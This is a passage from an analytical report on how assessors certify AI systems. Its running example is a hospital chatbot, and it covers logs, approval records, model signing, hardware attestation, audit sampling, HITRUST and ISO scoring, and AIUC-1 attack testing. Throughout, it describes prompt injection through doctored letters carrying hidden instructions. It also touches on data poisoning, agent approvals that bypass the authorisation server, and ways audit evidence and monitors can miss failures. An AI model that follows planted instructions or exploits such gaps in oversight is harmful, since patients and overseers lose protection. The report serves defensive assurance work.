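Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by keeping only fingerprints and basic facts, such as the time and the tool, in the main log. They store the full text separately, encrypted with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that each decrypted text matches its fingerprint. The supplier holds the keys, so the auditor depends on its cooperation. The design in *aiAuthZ* also lets a supplier erase the encrypted text after a set period, and the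 chain of fingerprints can still be verified. Whether that satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining facts reveal.

### Records of human approval

If the chatbot starts booking appointments, the supplier may claim that a person approves every booking. Zhao's invented firm makes a similar claim about e-mails, and two of its e-mails show how much the records can differ.

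The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, recorded at 10:02:11 that a named employee approved e-mailing a particular file to a particular recipient. The mail gateway recorded delivery of the same file to the same recipient at 10:02:15, and the agent's own log matches both records. Matching records from three separate systems are about the strongest evidence of this kind.

For the other e-mail, the agent's chat window recorded that the same employee clicked to confirm, but the authorisation server issued no permission. This e-mail broke the firm's policy, and one exception is enough to refute the claim about all of them. The conclusion depends on the server's log being complete. If the firm had lost the log for that hour, the assessor couldn't tell whether the server had issued permission.

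The click is weak evidence because it comes from the software that the approval was meant to restrain, and because it may not cover the final details. For the chatbot, a good approval record would identify the exact patient, clinic and time, and the booking system would refuse any booking without such a record. HITRUST requires only that the design let staff evaluate outputs and intervene in the model's actions. The suggested test is to confirm that they can, so a supplier could pass without any record of staff doing either.

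Even a perfect approval record doesn't prove that the person understood what they approved. An assessor might look at how often staff reject requests and how long they take to decide. A clerk who approved 300 bookings in an hour and rejected none was probably not reading them. Zhao suggests that approving a clearly defined batch once may be better than approving each action separately, since constant requests may encourage people to approve automatically.

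### Signed statements, signed files and signed hardware reports

Suppliers use "attestation" for several very different kinds of signed statements. A configuration attestation is a statement, signed by a person or a machine, that a system had certain settings or software at a certain time.

The simplest evidence is a signed letter from a manager stating that the filter was on throughout March. The manager then has a reason to check, and can be blamed if the statement was false. But the manager probably asked an engineer, who may have been wrong, and a digital signature doesn't change this. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of rented models, dismisses a provider's signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The assessor should ask for the records that the manager relied on.

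A signed model file is more specific evidence. The developer calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone who downloads the file can repeat the calculation to check the file. HITRUST requires this check, where applicable, for downloaded models, software packages, datasets and tools. The Cloud Security Alliance requires organisations to compare a model's hashes at least once a year and after it changes hands. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, provides free software for signing models of any size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

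A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one the developer signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this as assurance that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If an attacker poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model, the signature is still valid. The assessor also has to check whose key signed the model, because the OpenSSF's software accepts self-signed certificates and a valid signature may come from someone other than the developer.

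A build record describes how a piece of software was built and what went into it. Google (2023) recommends SLSA, a specification for signed build records. If a build record lists training data, it can help trace a reported poisoning attack, as can the records of data sources that ETSI requires. The OpenSSF plans to add training data sources to its signature format.

The chatbot supplier can't use these methods on its language model, because it rents the model and never receives the file. It would need remote attestation, in which a chip in the provider's server measures the software that is running and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a signed record for every answer, which an auditor would verify in five steps:

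1. Trace the chip's key back to the manufacturer.
2. Check the chip's signature on the record.
3. Compare the measured system software with a version known to be good.
4. Compare the model's hash with the one its developer published.
5. Calculate the hash of the answer and compare it with the one in the record.

If everything matches and the software in step 3 works properly, this is strong evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. It isn't evidence that the answer was safe, since the right model on the right chip can still follow instructions planted in a doctored letter. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) makes a similar point about Apple's cloud service for AI requests, where attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that the service used only the data a task needed.

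Remote attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, its keys and its firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* points out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the technology protects against software attacks but not against somebody with physical access to the machine, so an assessor has to examine the data centre separately. Speed is less of a problem, since the same survey reports that the encrypted link between processors slows a small language model by under 7% and a large one by close to zero.

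Limited availability is the bigger obstacle. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer hardware attestation through the interfaces that customers use to rent models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that offers it, with a public list of the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. It also mentions a technical design that Anthropic has published but customers can't yet use. Whether the chatbot supplier can obtain this evidence therefore depends on whose model it rents.

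| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or procedure | The supplier has decided what should happen | Staff ignore it, or somebody wrote it for the assessment | Version history; records of staff following it |
| Interview | Staff know the control and its exceptions | Staff misremember or repeat a rehearsed answer | Separate interviews; a demonstration |
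| Configuration export or screenshot | A setting was on at one moment | It comes from a test system, or the setting has no effect | An export the assessor watches; a history of changes |
| Log | The system did what the entries describe | Somebody edited it, or the software left events out | A second record from another system |
| Audit trail | Nobody altered the entries after the software wrote them | False entries verify, and missing ones leave no gap | Fingerprints held by an outsider; a second record |
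| Approval record | A person approved an action | It omits the details, or the person didn't read them | A separate system that ties approval to the exact action |
| Manager's signed statement | A named person takes responsibility | The manager relied on a mistaken colleague | The records behind the statement |
| Signed model file | The file is the one that the key's holder signed | The developer signed a poisoned model | A build record; security tests |
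| Build record | Somebody built the file in a certain way from certain inputs | It leaves out inputs, or the inputs were bad | A full list of training data |
| Hardware attestation | Certain software and a certain model ran on a genuine chip | The chip has a flaw, or the model received a malicious input | Software that outsiders can inspect; a secure data centre |

### One risk followed to its evidence

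*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small company assembled such evidence for a real product. Clone Systems, a security firm in Cyprus, sells SEUXDR, software that watches customers' computers for attacks. A language model reads the alerts and chooses how to respond, and software on the affected computer can then carry out the response. Six engineers prepared the product for the Act, identifying 30 risks and linking them to 65 controls and 27 legal objectives.

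One of the risks, RSK-102, is that the AI behaves in ways nobody foresaw. The team rated it critical and linked it to ten controls specific to AI, as well as ordinary ones such as approval for privileged actions and a record of changes to the "playbooks" that define the permitted responses. Three company policies support these controls. The legal objective behind them is to minimise the product's negative impact. The evidence consists of four items:

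- Logs of the AI's decisions, which show what it chose to do. The usual doubt about missing entries applies.
- Records of human approval. Their value depends on whether each one covers the exact action.
- A report on a test of the kill switch, which shows that somebody could stop the AI on the day of the test. SEUXDR falls back on fixed rules when the model is unavailable, so an assessor should ask whether the switch stops those as well.
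- A playbook for undoing the AI's actions. This is a plan, and only a rehearsal would show that it works.

The same team's evidence for an ordinary risk, weak login security, is quite different: an export of the access settings, login records, and screenshots of the password and two-factor settings. Those settings are nearly enough to show that the risk is controlled, because software that requires a second factor from everyone will normally keep doing so. No setting can establish what a language model will do next, so the team needed records of the AI in action. This took considerable extra work. The AI area had only four of the 30 risks but needed 14 controls, as many as any other area.

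The team stored each piece of evidence with the tool that produced it, the tool's version, the date, a hash of what the tool examined, a signed result and an owner. An assessor could use these details to catch a report on the wrong version of the software. Koutidis and colleagues also found that most gaps were in the paperwork. A control often worked, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. An assessor should therefore be slow to infer a missing safeguard from a missing document.

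No outside auditor examined any of this. Several authors work for Clone Systems, and the Act lets the company declare this product's conformity itself. The authors acknowledge that matching controls to legal objectives shows preparation but doesn't guarantee conformity.

### Grading the evidence separately from the result

Assessors who have gathered all this still need a way to record how strong it is. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, propose a separate grade for the evidence. They devised it for checking the privacy of AI features in phones and computers, but it fits the chatbot's filter well:

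| Grade | Kind of evidence | Example for the letter filter |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | An assertion in a policy | The supplier promises that the filter checks letters |
| E2 | A design or configuration that somebody can inspect | An export has the filter switched on for letters |
| E3 | A record of a real run, or a completed evaluation with a stated scope | A log entry records that the filter blocked a doctored letter |
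| E4 | A full set of tests, with cases that should fail, a statement of coverage and uncertainty, and repeats after changes | The filter's results on many kinds of doctored letter, before and after a model update |

A description of what a log should contain rates only E2, however detailed, until someone produces log entries. By the same reasoning, SEUXDR's decision logs and kill-switch report would rate E3, while its playbook for undoing actions would rate E2 at most.

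Chung and Badhe record the evidence grade separately from the test result and the maturity of the control, because strong evidence can show that a control failed. If the log records a doctored letter getting past the filter, the evidence is E3 and the result is a failure. If the supplier only promises that no doctored letter gets past, the claimed result is perfect but the evidence is E1. An assessor who combined grade and result into one mark might give both cases a middling score, and the hospital would not know whether to ask for better evidence or a better filter.

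Passing also takes more evidence than failing. In one of Chung and Badhe's invented examples, an assistant has 48 opportunities to use data it shouldn't touch and never does. They would call this inconclusive unless the testers had decided beforehand which situations the test needed to cover and had repeated it after changes. One confirmed use would be a failure. If there is no evidence either way, they record the control as undetermined rather than scoring it zero.

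The proposal has had little testing. One author and a colleague separately classified 20 items and agreed on 19, but 12 of those items belonged to categories in which the answer never varied, so Chung and Badhe draw no conclusion about reliability. The grade also doesn't depend on who wrote the record, which matters for certification. A log from the supplier's own software and one from the hospital's network could both earn an E3, although only the hospital's could show what the supplier's software left out. An assessor should therefore note next to each grade who wrote the record.

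## How assessors sample, score and decide

An assessor can't read every log entry or question every member of staff, so someone has to decide how much to check and how many failures to allow. These decisions vary widely between schemes.

### Three ways to check a control

SP 800-53A, a companion to NIST's control catalogue, gives assessors three methods for assessing the controls. They can examine something, such as a policy, a setting or a log; interview people; or test, which means running the system under known conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For the chatbot's letter filter, an assessor might examine the setting that turns it on, interview the engineer who maintains it, and test it by sending through a doctored letter.

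Under SP 800-53A, the assessor records each point as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". There is no total score, so a strong control can't make up for a weak one. Somebody else then decides whether the system is safe enough to use with the recorded weaknesses.

HITRUST has a longer list of largely similar methods, with some additions such as recalculating a figure that the supplier's software produced. It doesn't accept interviews alone as a basis for a score. Assessors may rely on evidence that is "persuasive rather than conclusive", but if two pieces of evidence conflict, they have to investigate until they can explain the difference.

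### On paper, on one day, or all year

HITRUST (2020) uses auditors' terms to distinguish a control's design effectiveness, which is how well it would deal with a risk if it ran as intended, from its operational effectiveness, which is whether it keeps running that way. A filter that reads only the nurses' questions has a design flaw, because it would miss doctored letters even if it ran perfectly for a year. A filter that reads the letters but crashes most weekends has an operating problem.

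The accountants who write SOC 2 reports make the same distinction. In a Type 1 report, they give an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also give an opinion on whether the controls worked over the months it covers. A hospital should generally prefer Type 2, because a supplier can get nearly all its controls in order for one day without maintaining them.

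HITRUST assessors sample things that exist at one moment, such as user accounts, from a current list. They sample things that happen repeatedly, such as software changes, from a period of at least 90 consecutive days. A new or repaired control must have run for 90 days before anyone tests it, and a new policy must be 60 days old. If the supplier switched on its letter filter last week, the assessor has to score the system as it was without the filter.

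Assessors sometimes have nothing to sample. If an event that should trigger a control hasn't happened for a year, HITRUST allows the full score for implementation, provided the assessor confirms from records that the event didn't happen. This is fair to the supplier, but the hospital should realise that a full score for a control such as reviewing threats after a security incident may mean that nobody has ever had to do the review.

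### What 25 clean records show

Suppose the chatbot now books appointments, and a clerk has to approve each one. The chatbot made 10,000 bookings last year. The assessor picks 25 at random and finds a proper approval for each. How many of the other bookings could lack approval?

If a share *p* of all bookings lacks approval, the chance that 25 bookings picked at random all have one is (1 − *p*)^25. If a fifth of bookings lacked approval, that chance would be 0.8^25, or about 0.4%, so a clean sample would let the assessor rule out a share that high with some confidence. If only one in a hundred lacked approval, the chance would be 78%, and a clean sample would be no surprise.

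The usual convention is to draw the line at 5%. The assessor looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean sample of *n* records would still turn up one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 25, *p* is about 11.3%, which is the upper bound on the true failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may well be zero, but the sample can't rule out that the clerk missed about 1,100 of the 10,000 bookings. The assessor would need 59 clean records to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

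For controls that people carry out by hand, HITRUST (2023) sets a minimum sample of 25 items, the number used in the example, when the population is 250 or more. The minimum is 10% for a population of 50 to 249 and three items for a smaller one. Controls on a fixed schedule have their own minimums. The last column of the table applies the same 5% threshold to each minimum, assuming that the assessor samples from a full year. Its figures are slightly lower than the formula gives because they account for the limited number of records.

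| Control | Minimum sample | Failures that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves 10,000 bookings | 25 bookings | About 1,130 |
| A manager approves 100 software changes | 10 changes | 24 |
| A manager approves 40 software changes | 3 changes | 24 |
| Daily check | 25 days | 39 of 365 |
| Weekly check | 5 weeks | 22 of 52 |
| Monthly check | 2 months | 8 of 12 |

A fixed sample size makes sense for large populations because population size barely affects the result. A sample of 25 records from 10,000 gives about as much evidence as 25 from a million. The small samples give much weaker evidence. If the assessor looks at two of the chatbot supplier's twelve monthly checks for suspicious changes and finds both in order, the supplier could still have skipped eight of the twelve.

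These numbers are only minimums, and the assessor also considers interviews, settings and procedures. A calendar reminder, a sensible procedure and two completed checks together justify more confidence than the two checks alone. But that extra confidence rests on the assessor's judgement, not on the sample.

For automated controls, HITRUST accepts a single test if the assessor also checks the setting behind it. In its Assessment Handbook's example of password rules, the assessor looks at the setting, then watches one user try and fail to choose a weak password. One test is enough because the software will treat the next weak password the same way. A filter for doctored letters is also automated, but catching one doctored letter is poor evidence that it will catch another with different wording, especially if the filter is a language model. The assessor needs to run a proper series of attacks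 to find out how many it catches.

### How samples go wrong

The formula holds only if the assessor chooses at random from a complete set of records. Neither condition is easy to meet.

HITRUST allows random, systematic or "haphazard" selection, as long as the assessor explains the choice. Haphazard selection means picking records by hand without a set method. Even when the choice feels random, people tend to avoid records that look long or awkward, which may be the ones with problems. The 11% bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to such a sample. Letting the supplier choose would be worse. HITRUST partly guards against suppliers preparing the sampled items by forbidding assessors to reveal, before fieldwork starts, which items they have picked from a current list.

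An incomplete population is probably the more serious problem. The handbook warns against checking for antivirus software by sampling computers from the antivirus program's own console, since every computer listed there has the program. Likewise, an assessor who samples bookings from the log of approvals will find an approval every time, so the sample has to come from another record, such as the hospital's appointment system.

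Many suppliers also use compliance software that collects evidence from their systems automatically. If someone sets it up with the wrong server or dates, the population will be missing records and nobody will notice. HITRUST therefore requires the assessor to inspect the query that produced the records or compare the results with the original system, for example by counting records in both. The assessor also can't pass a control just because the software marks it as passing.

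A low overall failure rate can hide a route on which the control always fails. Suppose 5% of bookings come through a new phone app that skips the approval step. A random sample of 25 bookings has a 28% chance of including none of these. An assessor who knew about the app would sample its bookings separately and find the problem in the first one tested. For this reason, HITRUST requires each population to be homogeneous, but an assessor can apply that rule here only after learning that the app exists.

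### HITRUST's arithmetic

After testing, a HITRUST assessor gives each requirement a score out of 100. In the fullest assessment, the r2, the score has five parts, which HITRUST calls maturity levels. The assessor rates each level at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the levels carry different weights.

HITRUST gives the example of an academic hospital that requires encryption on all laptops and phones. Its research staff's Macs are unencrypted because the staff resisted the requirement.

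| Level | Weight | What the assessor found | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15 | The rule covers every device | 100% | 15 |
| Procedure | 20 | Staff have instructions for everything except Macs | 75% | 15 |
| Implemented | 40 | Everything except the Macs has encryption | 75% | 30 |
| Measured | 10 | A console can report which devices have encryption | 25% | 2.5 |
| Managed | 15 | Nobody acts on the reports | 0% | 0 |
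| Total | 100 | | | 62.5 |

(HITRUST's guide gives the total as 62.25, but that is a slip in the addition.)

HITRUST applies the r2 threshold, which the handbook sets at 62, to the average score in each domain (a group of requirements on one subject). This hospital's encryption would narrowly meet the threshold if it were the only requirement counted.

The weights let good paperwork compensate for poor practice. A control with perfect policies, procedures, measurements and management that nobody had implemented would score 60, two points short of the threshold. If the supplier had implemented half of it, the score would be 80. These are extreme cases, since it is hard to see how a supplier could measure something it hadn't done. A supplier can also pass without measuring anything, because perfect ratings on the first three levels and nothing on the last two, which HITRUST makes optional,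 give a score of 75.

HITRUST scores only the Implemented level in its smaller e1 and i1 assessments, which avoids the paperwork problem. Their threshold is higher, at 83 for each domain.

### Rounding

To set each rating, the assessor rounds a percentage to one of the five steps. HITRUST's *Requirement Scoring Calculator* converts anything below 11% to 0, from 11% to below 33% to 25, from 33% to below 66% to 50, from 66% to below 90% to 75, and 90% or above to 100.

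The supplier that wrote a good threat register at launch but never reviewed it meets four of that requirement's five elements, if it has had no security incidents. The assessor rounds this score of 80% to 75%, so the supplier loses only a quarter of the implementation marks, even though an out-of-date register may be nearly useless against new attacks.

Rounding up can hide a weakness. In one of HITRUST's worked examples, a company's policy requires staff to document, test and approve all changes to three of its four systems, but leaves out testing for the fourth, the network. The average score across the four systems is 91.75%, which rounds up to full marks.

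Failures in a sample work similarly. In the same example, the assessor samples ten changes from each of two processes and finds that, in most cases, staff documented, tested or approved only a minority of them. The average is 31%, and the rating is 25. Under that method, finding two of the 25 bookings without approval would give 92%, and the control could still get full marks. Yet two failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 23%. The handbook requires assessors to weigh how every failure they find affects the score, so a careful assessor might mark the control down anyway.

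### How a missing control can pass

Averaging lets good controls make up for bad ones. With a threshold of 83, a supplier could score zero on one requirement in a six-requirement e1 domain, get full marks on the other five, and still pass with an average of 83.3.

The AI certificate is more lenient in this respect because HITRUST averages scores across all the AI requirements instead of within each domain. The hospital chatbot has 44 AI requirements. With an e1 or i1, it needs an average of 83, and it gets 84.1 if 37 requirements score 100 and seven score 0. With an r2, it needs 62, and it gets 63.1 if 37 requirements score 75 and seven score 0.

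Fewer than seven controls protect the chatbot against doctored letters, including the input filter and the check on retrieved data. A supplier could therefore lack all of them and still hold a valid AI security certificate, with no defence against the attack that matters most to its customers. The average doesn't prevent this, because a missing filter lowers it by exactly as much as a missing inventory, though a real supplier with such a large gap would probably have other weaknesses that lowered its average further.

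HITRUST deals with some of these weaknesses through corrective action plans, in which the supplier describes how it will fix the problem, names somebody responsible and gives a completion date. The supplier can get the certificate before it finishes or even starts the work, since "Not Started" is a permitted status.

In an e1 or i1, a supplier has to write a plan for a core requirement that falls short of full marks only if that requirement and its related ones average less than 80. If two related requirements score 50 and 100, the average is 75 and the weaker one needs a plan. If they score 75 and 100, the average is 87.5, and HITRUST records the weakness as a "gap" that doesn't require a plan. The r2 has similar rules with a threshold of 71. Under those rules, the academic hospital could need a plan for its Macs, depending on its related scores. Because it scored at least 62, it could instead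 accept the risk after a written analysis of how likely and how serious it is.

A supplier that inherits a poor score from its model provider has to enter the plan, even though only the provider can carry it out.

None of this appears in the certification letter a supplier is likely to send customers. The hospital should ask for the full report and look for requirements with low scores, starting with those on input filtering and retrieved data.

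### Major and minor nonconformities

When auditors find that a supplier doesn't meet a requirement of ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001, they record a nonconformity and classify it as major or minor rather than giving a score. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can add up to a major one if they point to a general breakdown.

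If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the supplier has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause before it grants the certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the supplier's plan for doing this. If the chatbot supplier had held one risk review two months late, the auditor would probably call that minor. If it had never assessed the chatbot's risks, that would surely be major, and good work elsewhere could not offset it.

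That makes the ISO approach stricter than an average in one way, but the result depends heavily on where the auditor sets the threshold. Because the audit concerns the management system, a doctored letter that got past the filter does not necessarily count as a nonconformity.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives auditors a maturity model for assessing companies that add the AI Controls Matrix to an ISO certificate. Auditors use it to score groups of controls by how well the company implements and manages them.

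The questionnaire behind STAR for AI is looser than either. In the early version of Level 2, companies could answer "yes" despite minor documented gaps. This resembles a minor nonconformity with an accepted plan, except that the company itself decided that the gap was minor. If the supplier's filter checked questions but not letters, the supplier might sincerely regard that as a small gap in a working filter. A hospital should therefore read about any documented gaps even when the answer is "yes".

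### Answers marked by a machine

The Cloud Security Alliance uses a language model to mark these questionnaires. It launched the service, Valid-AI-ted, for cloud companies in June 2025 and extended it to AI that November. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a passing questionnaire has met benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity drawn from the alliance's guidelines on implementing and auditing the matrix. The supplier receives a score for each question and domain. The detailed report goes only to the supplier, and the public sees a badge, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*.

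Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, gives speed and consistency as reasons for using a machine. The registry already held more than 4,000 assessments. Suppliers get feedback on each control within minutes, whereas they might have waited weeks for a person to spot-check their answers.

A language model can assess a fair amount from text. For a question about who reviews the filter's settings and how often, the model can check whether the answer includes a person and a frequency. It can detect an answer that only rewords the question. It might also detect that the supplier excludes checks on retrieved data in one place but describes letters as a source of attacks in another.

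A model that scores only a supplier's written answers can't tell whether they are true. One supplier might have an excellent letter filter and write, "Yes, we filter inputs." Another might have no filter but describe one in detail, with an owner, a review schedule and a procedure for blocked letters. The model would probably give the second supplier the higher mark.

Resubmission adds to the problem. Members of the Alliance can resubmit as often as they like and others up to ten times, and they get feedback on each control every time. Suppliers benefit a lot when they use this feedback to find and fix real weaknesses, but they can also earn the same badge by just rewriting their answers until they pass.

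Reavis describes a future version that would draw continuously on settings and audit logs. These would be a much better basis for a score, though the usual doubts about logs would still apply. For now, the badge is evidence that a supplier has written a complete and clear set of answers, which at least makes it easier to hold the supplier accountable for a false one.

### Replacing judgement with fixed rules

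Two assessors may score the same evidence differently, and an average score can hide a serious weakness. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to solve both problems with fixed rules that turn evidence into risk levels.

An assessor first scores each control from 0 to 3 against a written scale. For query limits, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The full list has 62 controls.

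Software then scores how feasible each known attack is, also from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. It uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Huang and colleagues linked each defence to their controls, some mandatory and some interchangeable. A defence can score no higher than its weakest mandatory control, while a set of interchangeable controls takes the score of its best one. The researchers also sorted the defences against each attack into core and optional ones. If any core defence scores 0, the attack gets a 3 regardless of the other scores. It gets a 0 only if every core defence scores 3 and every optional one scores at least 2.

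Suppose a defence against copying a model through repeated queries needs both access control and a query limit. A supplier with perfect access control and no limit scores 3 for the first and 0 for the second. Under these rules the defence scores 0 overall, not the average of the two, and if it is a core defence, the attack is rated at the easiest level.

Huang and colleagues checked the rules with a solver, a program that searches for a combination of scores that would break a stated property. Among other things, they tested whether the rules always give an answer and whether improving a control could make an attack look easier. The solver found no violation in 302 checks. This proves that the rules are consistent, but not that they describe real attacks correctly.

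They then applied the rules to five open-source AI projects. Using the projects' public files, they could judge only 15 of the controls, which covered 54 attacks, and they scored anything they couldn't find as 0. Next, they hypothetically raised up to eight controls per project to the top score and ran the rules again.

| Project | Attacks at the highest level, before and after | Attacks at the lowest level, before and after |
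|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 |
| vLLM | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Ultralytics | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 |
| TorchServe | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Cassava example | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 |

All five projects improved, but each still had many attacks at the highest level because the improvements didn't address the missing core controls. Under HITRUST's averaging, the same work would have raised the score and might have put a supplier above the threshold. Huang and colleagues also made two real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic software component inventory and vulnerability scan. In each project, this moved one attack from the second-lowest level to the lowest.

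The rules still leave room for judgement. A second assessor scored two of the projects from the same files, and the two assessors gave the same score in only 18 of 30 cases. Their scores were within one step of each other in 29 of the 30, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the disagreements probably wouldn't affect the results much. That seems optimistic, because in seven of the twelve disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a 0 can be enough to put an attack at the highest level. Running the rules on both sets of scores would have shown how much the disagreements changed the results.

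Some of the evidence was also thin. For access control and query limits, the assessors could rely on a project's own documentation, which is closer to a policy than to a test. Nobody attacked the projects to check whether the attacks with high ratings were easier to carry out.

The scores depend heavily on which controls the rule-writers make mandatory. When Huang and colleagues made all of them mandatory, every attack on every project scored at the highest level, before and after the improvements. When they made all of them interchangeable, the improvements reduced the total risk score by 10 to 23%, compared with 7 to 18% under the original rules. They recommend testing the rules on a few typical projects first and loosening them if more than about 90% of attacks score at the highest level.

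## Attack testing as certification evidence

Suppose the chatbot supplier has done everything the catalogues require for its letter filter. It has a policy, the filter is on, and the log for March records 10,000 letters checked and 12 blocked. An assessor can confirm all of this without learning how well the filter works, because a doctored letter that the filter missed would be logged as "checked, nothing found", just like a harmless one.

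A tester has to send doctored letters through the filter and count how many get past. One attempt is enough to test a password rule, but this filter needs many because an attacker can phrase a hidden instruction in countless ways, and a language model may follow the same instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next. Even a fully implemented filter can therefore fail some of the time.

AIUC-1's requirement on input filtering, B005, leaves this gap open. The scheme's catalogue is reproduced in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Under B005, a supplier "should" connect a tool that filters inputs before they reach the model, but only "may" evaluate the filter's accuracy from time to time. AIUC makes up for this with separate requirements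 for attack tests.

### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

Two AIUC staff members described the process in *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. A company often needs six months to prepare its policies and safeguards. Certification then takes about eight weeks, with testing in the first four.

To choose which risks to test, AIUC's staff first look at what the agent can do and where people use it. The supplier must also keep its own list of risks, graded by severity. For the hospital chatbot, disclosing one patient's letter to someone asking about another patient would surely be near the top. Prompt injection has its own requirement, so AIUC tests for it even if the supplier left it off the list.

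AIUC then designs scenarios to match. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, AIUC bases each simulation on a real incident and tests voice agents for risks specific to voice. The chatbot's test set would presumably include letters with hidden instructions worded in many ways. It should also include many ordinary letters, because a filter that blocked every letter would stop every attack but be useless to the nurses.

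Testers then run the attacks against the live agent. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear and Sigman both describe AIUC as testing the system in production. Moras writes in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the agents of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, were tested in "a representative enterprise configuration". That is reasonable when every customer has different settings, but a customer who switches off a safeguard no longer has the product that passed. Nobody should attack the hospital chatbot while it holds real patients' letters, so the testers would need a copy with invented letters, and the auditor should check that the copy's other settings match those of the real system.

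Somebody, or more likely software, then has to grade thousands of answers. To test for offensive speech, David Meyer of AIUC explains, testers submit a prompt meant to provoke it, grade the answer, and work out how likely the agent is to produce it. Leaks are easy to grade. If the testers plant a letter about an invented patient with an unusual name, any answer that wrongly contains the name is a failure. Dangerous medical advice is harder to grade because two doctors could disagree about it, so its pass rate deserves less trust than the one for leaks.

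AIUC combines these tests with a check of which safeguards the company has configured in the agent's code. If the chatbot resists every doctored letter but its code contains no filter, the resistance must come from the rented language model, and it could disappear the next time the provider changes the model.

The supplier repairs what the tests expose. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page from an audit firm provisionally accredited for the scheme, places this repair before certification, and Cursor went through two rounds of testing before it was certified. Repair improves security but makes the final result harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of 1,000 doctored letters get through and the supplier blocks those 30 wordings. A second run of the same 1,000 letters will find no failures, even if the filter would miss new wordings as often as before, so the retest needs new letters.

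At the end, the auditor sends a report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate. The supplier receives a full breakdown of the results, and Cursor offers its detailed results through an online portal. The hospital should ask the chatbot supplier for the results of every round, because the first round is probably the best guide to what an attacker with fresh ideas would achieve.

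AIUC runs the tests in-house for now, though it plans to let others run them. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained on the podcast that it is very hard to know whether somebody else has run such tests rigorously. A hospital could have the same difficulty judging AIUC's tests, and AIUC has a commercial interest in the certificates.

### What rests on tests and what rests on documents

The July 2026 catalogue has 51 active requirements. Six of them call for tests by an outside party, at least every three months:

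| Requirement | What the testers look for | A failure by the hospital chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Attacks that work, prompt injection included | A doctored letter makes it disclose another patient's details |
| C010 | Harmful outputs | It recommends a dangerous dose |
| C011 | Outputs outside its purpose | It gives a nurse its views on an election |
| C012 | Other serious risks on the supplier's own list | It mixes up two patients with the same name |
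| D002 | Invented facts | It quotes a letter that doesn't exist |
| D004 | Misuse of tools | It books an appointment that nobody approved |

For the other 45, the auditor relies on policies, settings, code, logs and similar evidence. This is often appropriate because attack testing can't be applied to documents such as a breach response plan or a list of the countries where a supplier processes data. A few of the 45 do involve testing by the supplier itself, such as the tests it must run before releasing a significant change.

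Two requirements, on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction, let the supplier present the model developer's test results. The developer is better placed to run these tests, but its results don't cover what the supplier has built on top of the model. AIUC acknowledges in its advice to banks that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish that a particular product is under proper control.

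*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy the requirements on safety (group C) and society (group F). For the July catalogue, the warning fits the society group well but overstates the problem for safety. The safety group contains three of the six test requirements, although many of its other requirements rely on the supplier's own records.

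The catalogue doesn't specify, for any of the six requirements, how many attacks may succeed before an agent fails. Moras reports that Cursor "passed", and Limebear mentions pass and fail rates for each category, but a hospital can't tell from either what rate counts as a pass. Mindgard, which sells attack tests, adds in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC has published no procedure for suppliers that fail.

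Keeping the scenarios secret is reasonable, because a supplier that knew them could prepare for only those. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the pass mark, because a supplier that knows it must stop 99 doctored letters in 100 still has to build a filter that stops them. AIUC recommends that banks record an "acceptance criterion" for each test, and its own certificate would be much more informative if it included one.

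### What HITRUST and ETSI ask for

HITRUST checks only that a supplier carries out evaluations such as red teaming, so a supplier could meet the requirement even if half of its red team's attacks succeeded.

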